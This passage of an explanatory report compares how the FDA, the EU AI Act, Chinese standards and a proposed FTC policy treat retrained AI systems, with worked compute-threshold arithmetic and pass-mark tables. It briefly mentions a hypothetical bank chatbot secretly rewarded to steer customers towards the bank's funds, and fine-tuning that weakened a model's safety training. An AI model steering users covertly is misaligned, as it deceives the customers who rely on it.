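| Impact assessment | A quieter alarm might miss patients; the comparison has to rule this out |

Reweighting is an obvious way to make this change, but it can also make the model miss more unstable patients, which the pass mark guards against. Suppose the current version detects 90% of unstable patients and gives ten false alarms a day. If the maker raises the weight on false alarms too far, the retrained version might give only three a day but detect 84% of unstable patients, and it would fail. A version that gives six false alarms a day and still detects 90% could pass and go straight to hospitals.

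In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes before it begins. The maker has to apply again, even if the product is better, because the plan didn't include prediction and the device now has a new use.

The FDA therefore requires evidence of testing for every retrained version. But for changes within the plan, it reviews the test method in advance and leaves the maker to judge and file the results. This works best for changes a developer can foresee. OpenAI could not have written a plan for removing goblins before noticing them, although a plan could have covered a general method for correcting unwanted habits.

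### Planned and unplanned changes in the EU

The AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Providers must assess these systems before release and again after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

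The bank's investment chatbot probably isn't high-risk, but a system that decides who gets a loan would be. If the bank planned to retrain that system every quarter, it could describe the changes in its technical documentation, along with the measures that keep the system compliant. Article 43 grants this exception to systems that "continue to learn" after release. Periodic retraining probably qualifies too, since the definition of substantial modification covers only unplanned changes.

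The Act demands different things for different kinds of retraining:

| Retraining | Legal effect | What the developer must produce |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system, planned change | No new assessment | A description written in advance, including how the system will stay compliant |
| High-risk system, substantial modification | New assessment | Test results and updated documentation |
| General-purpose model, by its own provider | Still the same model | Updated documentation, including evaluation results |
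| General-purpose model, by another company, above the compute threshold | That company becomes a provider | Documentation of the modification |
| General-purpose model, by another company, below the threshold | No new duties as a model provider | Nothing under these rules |

A new assessment often involves less outside scrutiny than the FDA's procedure. For credit scoring, for example, the provider assesses its own system, and no authority approves the retraining plan first. These duties also don't apply yet, because a law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028, as Cornelißen notes.

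Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate the model and test it against attacks. Providers of other general-purpose models must report evaluation results in their documentation, but the Act sets no pass mark for those evaluations.

The compute threshold comes from guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a fixed threshold of about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ for one with systemic risk.

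A common estimate puts training at six operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would have taken

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, so its threshold is about $2.1 \times 10^{24}$. If the bank fine-tuned this model on 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, for three passes, it would use about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$. It could repeat that run more than 150,000 times before reaching the threshold.

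Reweighting an existing chatbot will therefore almost never make a company a provider. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Even a training run on harmless data, far below the threshold, can weaken a model's safety training, as happened with Llama 2.

### China's numerical pass marks

Chinese regulators require a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion. A technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), sets out what the provider should test. It measures the share of sampled answers that contain none of 31 listed safety risks, and it limits needless refusals too:

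| Questions | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of them |
| That the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| That the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The document also tells providers to repeat their own safety assessment after important updates to the model, which means producing new test evidence. It doesn't specify how large an update must be to count as important.

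The limits on violations and refusals resemble the bank's but are much looser. The pass mark also applies to the measured rate, not to an upper confidence bound, so a model with a true failure rate of 11% on the first set would still pass about one time in six. China has since adopted a national standard on the same subject. CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, says in its introduction that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

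### Could obeying one law break another?

In the United States, a federal agency has suggested that some output limits could themselves be illegal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In July 2026 it published the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. The argument, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets it out, runs roughly as follows:

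1. AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the most accurate and useful answer that technology allows.
2. Customers reasonably rely on this.
3. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal may therefore be deceiving them.
4. Wanting to comply with a state law is no defence.
5. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with federal law, which overrides it.

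The FTC's main example is a Colorado law on AI and discrimination. Colorado had already replaced the original version in May, but the FTC also objects to the new one because a developer could still be liable for discriminatory results when customers use its product. The loan classifier described earlier, retrained with different weights for different groups of applicants, is close to what the FTC has in mind.

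Under the proposal, ordinary factual errors caused by technical limits don't count as deception. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks raise no issue either. A company can also avoid deception by disclosing its aims, but a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

The case in favour rests on how much people now depend on these systems for financial, legal and medical questions. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute, argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that this dependence has made the systems' integrity a consumer protection issue. If a bank secretly rewarded its chatbot for steering customers towards the bank's own funds, few people would dispute that this was deceptive.

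The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 colleagues from other states and the District of Columbia asked the FTC to drop the proposal. They argue that developers shape every model through their choice of data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so there is no neutral output for state laws to distort. They also argue that customers expect products to comply with the law, and that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law overrides state law.

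Their first point fits what is known about how training works. But their claim that changes made to meet legal duties don't reduce accuracy is too strong. Some limits barely reduce it, while others, like Entesari and Fazlyab's constraint on the mathematics task, reduce it a great deal, so the effect of each limit has to be tested.

Sayyed (2026), writing for the think tank TechFreedom, uses the FTC's own exception to argue against step 5. If disclosure prevents deception, a company can comply with both state and federal law by obeying the state law and telling its customers. The FTC could reply that state laws still obstruct federal policy by pushing developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully, as Arnold & Porter point out. That claim is weaker than a claim of direct conflict, and no court has tested it. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the proposal would violate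 the First Amendment by making a government agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough.

The bank's own limit looks fairly safe under this theory, because the chatbot discloses it each time it says it can't give personal investment advice. Giving vaguer answers without disclosing the limit would be riskier. In both cases, the proposal calls only for customers not to be misled about the model's aims, and not for test results or a record of the retraining.

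The FTC voted 2–0 to publish the proposed statement, and the comment period closed on July 31. At the end of August, the official record still listed it as a proposal with no effective date. Even if the FTC adopts it, the statement will be guidance on how the agency reads an existing law, and a company could dispute that reading in court.
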